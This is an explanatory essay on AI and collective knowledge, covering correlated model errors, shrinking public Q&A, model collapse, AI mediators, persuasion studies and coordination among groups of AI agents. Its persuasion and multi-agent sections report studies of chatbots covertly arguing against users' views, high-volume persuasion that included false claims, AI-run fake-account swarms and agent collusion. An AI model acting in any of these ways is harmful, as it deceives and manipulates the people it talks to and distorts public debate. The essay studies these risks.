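Few people defer completely to AI, but partial deference can still make a crowd less accurate. Suppose a million people make guesses with independent errors of variance σ², and each then settles halfway between their own guess and the advice of one shared model that is as accurate as a typical person. Each person's error variance halves, but every guess now contains half of the model's error, which averaging cannot remove. The variance of the crowd's average is therefore about σ²/4, the same as for four people guessing independently. Without the model, the crowd's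 average would have been almost exactly right.

That example overstates how independent people's errors were before AI, since people have always shared textbooks, newspapers and prejudices. If their errors already correlated at 0.3, the million people were only about as informative as three independent people, and adding a model with unrelated mistakes would improve the crowd. The effect of AI therefore depends on how similar models' mistakes are to one another and to ours.

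### How alike the models are

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of short stories access to ideas from a language model. Six hundred people then evaluated 293 stories. They rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes the resulting dilemma. Writers whose ratings rise have a reason to use AI again, but the more of them do so, the less novel their stories may be as a whole. The experiment covered only one kind of story and used a model from 2023.

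Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, a Chinese and an American model both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

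How high these scores are depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8, but Jiang and colleagues call this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

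Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river in 80.5 percent of the time metaphors from 15 newer models, so the concentration is real. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether 80 percent is more than a human crowd would produce. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online sample, but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

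They had more success simply by changing the prompt. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of the answers that an AI labeller could sort fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Questions with right answers give firmer evidence, because researchers can tell agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models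 made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures robust to extreme items. By the formula above, those 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong.

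Some of this correlation comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option in a law exam misleads students too, and harder questions make any group look more uniform. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about monoculture can change drastically with the baseline and the choice of models and questions. There is good evidence that a panel of models contains far fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, but most of these studies did not test whether it contains fewer than a panel of people.

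### Who writes down the next answer

A society also needs new observations, and volunteers writing in public have supplied many of the practical ones. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions where anyone can read them. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots. Annual questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. Over the next three years, however, the annual total fell 92 percent from its 2022 level.

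Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from about a third of all Python questions to 7 percent in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The share of questions on rare topics also grew. Losing basic questions may matter little, since an archive hardly needs another explanation of how to write a loop. But the total shrank so much that, if the Python shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions also fell, from roughly 17,000 a month in 2022 to under 2,000 in December 2025.

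On smaller sites, it is hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a sister site for developers who work with the cryptocurrency Ethereum fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the typical wait for a first answer grew from about three hours to thirteen. But the most experienced members' share of accepted answers had already fallen from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022, so the experts were leaving before ChatGPT arrived.

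Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the others, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They also ran the same analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found differences as large as those that other researchers had attributed to it. This casts doubt on published estimates of an 8 to 25 percent decline, but chance variation can hardly explain Stack Overflow's overall decline since 2022. The six months studied also came early in people's adoption of chatbots. Programmers may also have had the best substitute, because they can run a chatbot's answer and see at once whether it works.

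Questions that people used to post on public websites now go to AI companies in private conversations. A programmer who fixes an unusual fault this way leaves no public page for the next programmer to find. The company may learn from the conversation, but the public and rival companies do not.

Wikipedia has lost readers more than writers. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles on core topics and found that views across eight languages had fallen by 26 percent since 2016–19. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by between 43 and 85 percent, while biographies and geography held up much better. Villa thinks language models are probably the largest cause, but not the only one. Views fell least in English, though people have probably used chatbots most in that language.

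*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI summaries on visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing the summaries above American search results in May 2024, before it did so in Europe. English articles lost about 5 percent of their visits from search engines, or some 100 million visits a month, compared with the German and French versions of the same articles. That average includes many readers who never saw a summary, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

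The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer readers could eventually mean fewer writers. Its draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that 5 billion people consume Wikipedia's content in some form, often through search engines and AI, while about 273,000 edit it. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and reports that new registrations fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2025.

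The editing records so far support that view. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) tracks English Wikipedia over nearly 25 years. Editing peaked around 2007, and a shrinking core of editors now does more of the work. The share of editing sessions that included some discussion of policy fell from 67 percent in 2011 to 25 percent in 2025. Work on policy pages dropped when ChatGPT appeared, but the long-term trends did not change. The study used article editing as its baseline, so it could not show whether AI had reduced article editing too.

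### When models learn from models

If people write less and models write more, future models will train increasingly on the output of earlier ones. This can reduce the models' quality and variety, a problem called model collapse. Suppose a rare fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a developer trains the next model on a thousand documents written by the present one. Even if the fact appears in the present model's output as often as in people's writing, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the thousand documents contains it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If the next model sees nothing else, the fact is permanently lost. Rare content disappears first, and after enough rounds the model's output may collapse into a narrow range, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes.

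The decisive condition for model collapse is that models train only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data in each generation, and that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the result. Developers normally keep the old human text and add synthetic text to it. If each round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share is one tenth after nine rounds and keeps falling towards zero. Even so, according to *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), the models' error will probably not grow without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains that adding fresh human data in each round also prevents collapse.

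*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some types of models collapse severely even when the old data stay in the training set. *Context Collapse* describes a result in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These findings seem to contradict the hopeful results because researchers use "collapse" for different things. A model can be stable over many generations and still be worse than one trained only on human text.

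Most of this theory also assumes that nothing corrects the errors. In practice, developers can filter out synthetic text, and they reward models for answers that a computer can check, which adds information from outside the model. A gradual loss of rare knowledge therefore seems more plausible than a general slide into nonsense, since a filter that keeps typical text will also remove unusual pages written by people. Even a perfectly preserved archive contains nothing about faults in future software. Han and colleagues found some evidence that people still write about new subjects. Questions about OpenAI's own programming interface, which had little earlier material, became almost 19 times more common as a share of Stack Overflow.

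### How AI could widen what people know

A chatbot is an extra source for someone who has had access to very little. Henner notes that Hindi Wikipedia has about 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and Pew Research Center ranks it 25th in all-time page views although Hindi is the third most spoken language. A model that can explain an English medical article in Hindi gives its user views that no local library held. In the earlier example of a crowd whose errors correlate at 0.3, the members could give half the weight to a model whose error has the same variance as their shared mistake but is unrelated to it. The crowd's variance would then fall from 0.3σ² to 0.15σ². It would not fall if the model had learned the same mistake from their writings.

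AI can also help people add to the public record. Editors of Korean Wikipedia adopted WikiVault, a tool that uses a large language model. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the tool substantially expanded articles and that much of the added text remained weeks or months later. In the week of the edit, the expanded articles received 1.42 times as many views as similar articles, and the advantage lasted at least four weeks. New articles gained views only briefly. The number of new articles on subjects that English Wikipedia lacks stayed roughly stable, so the tool does not seem to have crowded out distinctively Korean content. English Wikipedia, by contrast, blocked text from language models in March 2026.

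Translation also reduces variety. When everyone reads the English account in their own language, an error in it reaches everyone. Translation helps most when it runs in both directions, so that a Korean doctor's observation reaches readers in Brazil as easily as a Brazilian doctor's reaches readers in Korea.

AI's largest potential gain may be in linking distant fields. A hundred specialties make 4,950 pairs, and hardly any researcher reads widely in more than two or three specialties. A model trained on all of them could show a dermatologist that veterinary researchers have already described the same reaction in dogs, even if no person had connected the two facts before. The argument is strong, but it is easier to find examples than to measure how often such links are both new and correct. If every dermatologist asks the same model, they will all get the same link, and nobody will look at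 others.

One reason to build models that differ is that one may have the right answer when others don't. Between them, the 15 models that failed as a voting panel on Colombian law had the right answer to almost every question, but the majority vote discarded some of that knowledge. A lawyer who looked up the statute whenever the models disagreed could recover some of it. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies Page's identity to teams of AI forecasters and ranks each model by how much worse the best team would be without it. On that measure, a mediocre model with unusual errors can rank above a second excellent one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that differences in how models appear to produce their answers predict how often they fail together, which would let a buyer choose a varied panel in advance.

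Variety among models also protects later generations. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports this but warns that even a group of models can degenerate if they train only on their collective output. Variety is hard to sustain commercially because each customer wants the most accurate model, and the benefit of an unusual one goes mostly to people who did not pay for it.

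### What to measure

Studies that measure only whether AI makes individuals more accurate, or only whether it makes their answers more alike, cannot show whether it widens or narrows what a group knows. When a very large group averages its answers, the remaining variance is ρσ², the correlation between individuals' errors multiplied by the variance of each individual's errors. AI narrows what the group knows if it raises this product and widens what the group knows if it lowers the product. If a model halves individual variance, the group is worse off only if the correlation more than doubles.

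To measure this directly, researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to work without AI, with one shared model, or with one of several models chosen for their differences. Everyone would forecast events that had not yet happened, so that no model could have learned the answers, and the researchers would compare the error of each group's average forecast. The experiment should run for many rounds, because a community could do well in the first year by copying the best method and then have nothing left to try. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community of scientists whose AI adviser gives everyone the best method found so far, and tracks how good and how varied the methods are over time.

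Supply needs a different measure, because page views and question counts show where people go but not what they find out. Researchers could sample new software faults or newly recognised drug side effects and record how long a correct explanation took to appear publicly. Comparing the years before and after 2022 would show whether private conversations with AI had slowed the spread of new knowledge or faster discovery had more than offset that effect.

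Both measurements need people who work without AI, and the suspect answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot show how hard it has become to recruit them online. Researchers would probably have to supervise participants in person. They would do well to start with subjects in which few people consult a model yet, while it is still possible to find enough people for a baseline without AI.

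## AI in public debate: mediator or persuader?

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do, and democracies settle such disagreements by arguing and voting. AI now takes part in these arguments in all three roles. A small group can use it as a tool to draft a shared position, which the members then accept or reject. On the social network X, it is a component, since AI systems write many of the notes that correct misleading posts. Political campaigns use it to persuade voters, and in that role it can be a rival to the people it talks to.

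### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system copies a technique of human mediators, who meet each party in private before suggesting something that everyone might accept.

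A group of about five people considers a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion. One language model uses the opinions to write many possible statements of the group's view, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system runs a ranked-choice election with these predictions to pick which statements to show. The members rank those statements, write private criticisms of the winner, and then rank revised versions. A round takes about 15 minutes.

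Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator, with some training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a small lead over amateurs, and no professional mediator took part. The criticisms helped. In later tests with 1,692 people, members chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time, and they ranked revisions lower when the machine had written them without seeing the criticisms.

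Tessler and colleagues measured convergence as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a split of 70 to 30 scores 40. The score rose by about eight points on average, which would turn 70 to 30 into 74 to 26. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. Groups did seem to converge when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the method may explain the effect more than the AI does.

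A mediator that seeks approval might side with the majority. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 percent of the members. The first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and criticism raised it to 0.36 in the revised drafts. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The team repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. Separate groups may shift the same way because they found the better argument or because the machine is biased towards one side. Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between the side that a group's statements leaned towards and the direction in which the group moved. This is evidence against a crude bias, but the test would not detect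 a model that words one side's reasons more attractively. The machine also does not check facts, and these participants heard no experts, so a group that shared a false belief could have ended up more united behind it.

### Notes that AI writes and volunteers rate

AI-written notes on X reach the public every day, whereas nobody had to act on the Habermas Machine's statements. Volunteers on X propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, but people still rate them.

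Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the largest AI writer, mostly on the company's chatbot Grok. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* reports that in June 2026 their writer proposed 41 percent of all notes and produced 52 percent of the notes that X displayed, while using only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. The total number of notes displayed per day rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived.

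In an outside test, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X. X displayed 13 percent of its notes, against 18 percent of human notes, but volunteers rejected only 1 percent of the AI notes as unhelpful, against 4 percent of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. According to Miller and colleagues, the AI notes did better than the human average once Li and Bakker adjusted for this.

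Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that AI writing has partly replaced human writing, although they describe it as an addition. If the number of displayed notes grew to 1.86 times its old level and one AI writer now supplies 52 percent of them, everyone else supplies 0.48 × 1.86, or about 0.89 of the old total. That remainder includes other AI writers, so human volunteers must be getting at least a tenth fewer notes displayed than before, provided the June share still held in September, when the growth figure ends. Some volunteers may have left X for other reasons. Others may see that a machine has already written a note and move on, which would fit the finding that 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal.

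The writer also learns from past ratings what volunteers approve of, and separate models predict whether a draft will succeed. X lets a writer with a net approval rate of 10 percent publish up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent up to 500. Approval and accuracy went together when people wrote the notes. In an earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The June figures measure only approval, so they don't show whether this still holds when software writes for approval.

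### Debate champions against AI

Finding words that five people will accept takes much the same skill as finding words that change one person's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 conversations with nearly 7,000 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

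The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters returned to practise against the AI and could see what it would have said at any moment in their old conversations. They then made 54 percent more factual claims but were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could be chance.

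Limiting the AI's speed and message length reduced its advantage more than training the people did. Without limits, it answered within a second in messages of almost 300 words. When the researchers restricted it to the debaters' pace of about 50 words after a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's advantage seems to come from saying a great deal quickly. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false, which means that people who rely on spotting falsehoods during the conversation are poorly protected.

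In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7, although the canvassers' firm had years of experience raising money for that charity. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, and changes in attitude did not reliably go with changes in behaviour.

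When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither they nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People rarely set aside 15 minutes to let someone change their mind about policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive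 conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Both studies found that an open conversation with AI shifts opinion considerably in the short term. Velez and colleagues add that persuasive power has little effect unless people spend time on the argument. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

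Their result doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless. The chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, so participants may have resisted its hidden arguments or simply heard few of them. Testing a chatbot that steers users towards the subject would distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people who ask a chatbot which candidate to vote for might be easier to persuade than people who mention taxes in passing. The chatbot pushed each user away from their own view, whereas a company with a political aim would push everyone the same way. A one-point shift in the same direction among most of a country's voters could decide a close election.

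Campaign figures give an idea of how many people want these conversations. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it sent more than 3 million text messages in the 2026 midterm campaign and held over 35,000 conversations. If each conversation worked as well as the open one run by Velez and colleagues, which is a generous assumption, about 7,000 people would have changed their answer. If the effect then faded as Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 1,000 would still hold the new view months later. A campaign that held its conversations in the last week before the election would keep more of these changes until the vote.

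Campaigns may get more for their money from AI persuasion than from advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign ads did. Most American states do not require a campaign to tell voters that they are texting with AI. Labeling messages as AI may not help much on its own, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make messages less persuasive. Teaching people something about how AI persuades may do more, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

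### Crowds that may not be real

People also change their minds when they think many others already have. Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) that AI agents could run large numbers of fake accounts that coordinate with one another, join real communities and look like a popular movement. Forty accounts under one operator provide no more evidence than one, but readers may take them for forty separate people who agree, and be swayed even if no account wins an argument.

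Foreign operations have tried to influence voters, but there is much less evidence that they changed opinions. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes a Russian operation that used more than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts on X and 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles, and American intelligence agencies judged foreign efforts in the midterms to be minimal overall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, and they are not. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) suggests this is because most people follow little political news and won't follow more just because AI produces more of it.

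Election results are a poor measure of how well AI persuades voters. Sponsors, most of them Republican, spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Democrats attacked in those advertisements won in Michigan and Texas. But polls had already predicted a Democratic victory that year, and the candidates might have won by more without the advertisements. Evidence from investigations is also biased, because an operation that nobody notices leaves no record of whether it worked. A platform that uncovers a network of fake accounts could check whether users who happened to see more of the network's posts changed what they wrote afterwards, but researchers depend on the platforms for such data.

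Fake crowds can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes allow people to dismiss real evidence as made up. This may most affect people trying to organise, who can no longer easily show that their supporters exist.

### Publics that can contest the rules

In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han make a broader complaint about AI and democracy. They object to research that treats democracy as a way to gather and reconcile individuals' opinions, often from a randomly chosen group that meets for a short time. They call the Habermas Machine "genuinely new", but they think politics mostly consists of organised groups that compete for power over many years. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win, but members of a group that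 disbands after an hour have no such chance.

They take their idea of a public from the philosopher John Dewey. A public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act on it together. One of their examples is the system that allocates donated kidneys to American patients. Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over a new algorithm, but later had to include patients and donors' families who had other ideas about fairness. It took them ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. The other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota of churches, Muslim organisations, child-care centres and others. In 2022 the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion enraged some members and pleased others, but their leaders, who had been meeting regularly for years, kept the coalition together. In 2023 it helped pass major social legislation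 with a majority of one in the state senate.

Two successes do not show that organised publics usually work this well, and Farrell and Han acknowledge that civic associations helped the Nazis to power in Germany. Random selection also reaches people whom no organisation represents. But the criticism does identify a gap in the experiments. Tessler and colleagues measured whether people agreed at the end of a session, and nobody tested whether the agreement would last if it meant a real loss for some of them. Farrell and Han suggest that the machine might serve a coalition like ISAIAH, whose members arrive with interests and keep them.

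They see a similar problem in campaigns that send each small group of voters its own appeal. Such a campaign may win votes but leave its supporters with no ties to one another. AI canvassers could make this worse by replacing volunteers, who may stay in the party after the campaign. The Vector partner instead expects campaigns to know their voters better than ever. Both may be right, because the campaign gets the transcripts but the voters never hear from each other. If parties need fewer volunteers, members lose one way to influence them, which is a small case of gradual disempowerment.

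In the kidney example, patients and families could argue about the rules inside the algorithm, whereas the designs that place AI in public debate mostly let people contest what the AI writes.

| Design | Who controls the AI | How participants can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | The researchers, who chose the questions, models and voting rule | Criticise the draft and rank the revisions |
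| AI notes on X | Whoever runs each writer, within X's quotas | Rate the note or write another |
| Collaborative Notes on X | The company, whose model Grok writes the draft | Rate the draft or suggest changes |
| Campaign chatbots | The campaign and its supplier | Argue back or stop replying |

Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, comes closest to the Habermas Machine, because Grok revises its draft in response to volunteers' ratings and comments. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines whether those comments improve the notes. Neither Collaborative Notes nor the Habermas Machine gives people a way to say that the question itself is wrong. The Habermas Machine could offer a "none of these" option and publish the members' opinions anonymously beside the statement, so that anyone could check what the statement left out.

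Participants also see only part of what a system does. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents talk with people about AI policy. The instructions forbid manipulation and deceit, and they also give the agent the person's earlier survey answers and a private scratchpad for making plans. The company's note writer on X can delete its own notes after as few as three ratings if it predicts that they will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it can also remove notes that other raters might have approved.

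X is more open than the other designs in that it publishes the ratings and the code of the algorithm that weighs them, and lets outsiders run their own AI writers. By June, 32 of the 65 accounts that had started X's entry tests for AI writers had published notes. A patients' association could build a writer that looks for false claims about a drug, and if the notes kept failing, the association could study the data to find out why. But the association would have no vote on the rule that decides which notes everyone sees.

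## How large groups of AI agents behave

AI agents would have to act together to form fake crowds on social media, patchwork AGI (a network with general ability that none of its members has) or Critch's production web of automated companies. Developers have mostly tested AI models one at a time, but a model that behaves well alone may behave differently among hundreds of others.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures in groups of AI agents by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents with the same aim fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different aims reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, as when sellers keep prices high together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as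 models get better at communicating, but more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

In an experiment on miscoordination, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Unmodified copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one copy on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, although each copy followed its own country's rules. Testing either copy alone would not have revealed the problem.

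### Agreement without instructions

Agents that can see one another's choices may settle on a common rule by themselves. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested how large a group can be and still do this. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail. Half of a group of identical agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. Neither answer is right, the prompt does not ask for agreement, and the agent has no memory of earlier rounds. The team used letters because models tend to prefer "yes" when given "yes" and "no".

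In groups of 50, where each agent chose about ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in none. De Marzo and colleagues then measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. If N₊ of the N agents support one letter and N₋ support the other, the average opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first letter closely followed

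P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with the atoms around them.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks k with a probability of 60 percent, which is the share k already has, so the majority does not grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77 percent and the majority keeps growing. Even then, unanimity is harder to reach in a bigger group, because an agent with a β of 3 still dissents from a unanimous group about once in 400 choices. A group of 50 will usually have no dissenters, while a group of 1,000 will have two or three at any moment. The expected number of dissenters is about N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds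 half the natural logarithm of N.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which a group would practically never reach full agreement. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test could reach full agreement in larger groups.

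The team timed only one run of GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents, the headline figure, and all ten models date from 2024 or earlier. The university's press release, carried by AlphaGalileo as *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the figure with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom one person can keep up a relationship. But nobody gave a thousand people the same task of choosing from a list of letters. People might well agree on k if they could read the list. In ordinary life, they usually fail to agree because they want different things.

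It is also unclear what the critical size measures. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that it is a limit on reading. Models in groups of any size recognise a strong majority, but they get worse at recognising a weak one as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had tested the models on simple counting and found no major difference between models or list lengths, which is evidence against this explanation. But a model that can count may not do so when asked only for its opinion.

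Other experiments let agents see less. In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs, each picks a name from a shared pool, and both gain if the names match. According to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of 24 settled on one name within 15 rounds for every model but one, and groups of 200 also settled on one. A later study by some of the same researchers found that group size can change which name wins. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that groups using the same model and playing the same game reached opposite outcomes only because one group was bigger. City St George's, the London university where the senior author works, adds that the size at which the outcome changes depends on the model and the decision. However, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that open-model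 agents with competing incentives mostly failed to agree unless everyone could communicate with everyone. When they could talk only to neighbours, they formed groups no larger than those formed by agents moving at random, and sometimes smaller.

### When more witnesses split the group

In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), agents try to work out which country a hidden flag belongs to, so they can agree on a wrong answer, unlike agents that only have to agree on an arbitrary label such as "k". Each agent sees a small piece of the flag and guesses the country. Agents then meet in random pairs, and one tells the other its guess, sometimes with a reason. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it has received. Pavlova and Tanaka say the group has reached consensus when 85 percent of its agents name the same country. They call it polarised when there is no consensus and at least two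 countries are each named by a quarter of the agents.

With GPT-4o agents, accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Small groups sometimes converged on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but they split more often between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one run with the French flag, four agents did not have enough evidence, sixteen agreed on France, and sixty-four split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

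The explanation starts with the probability that at least one agent holds a piece that points clearly to one country. Suppose 20 percent of pieces point clearly to France and 4 percent point clearly, but wrongly, to Peru.

| Agents | Chance that someone has clear evidence for France | Chance that someone has misleading evidence for Peru |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 15% |
| 16 | 97% | 48% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 93% |

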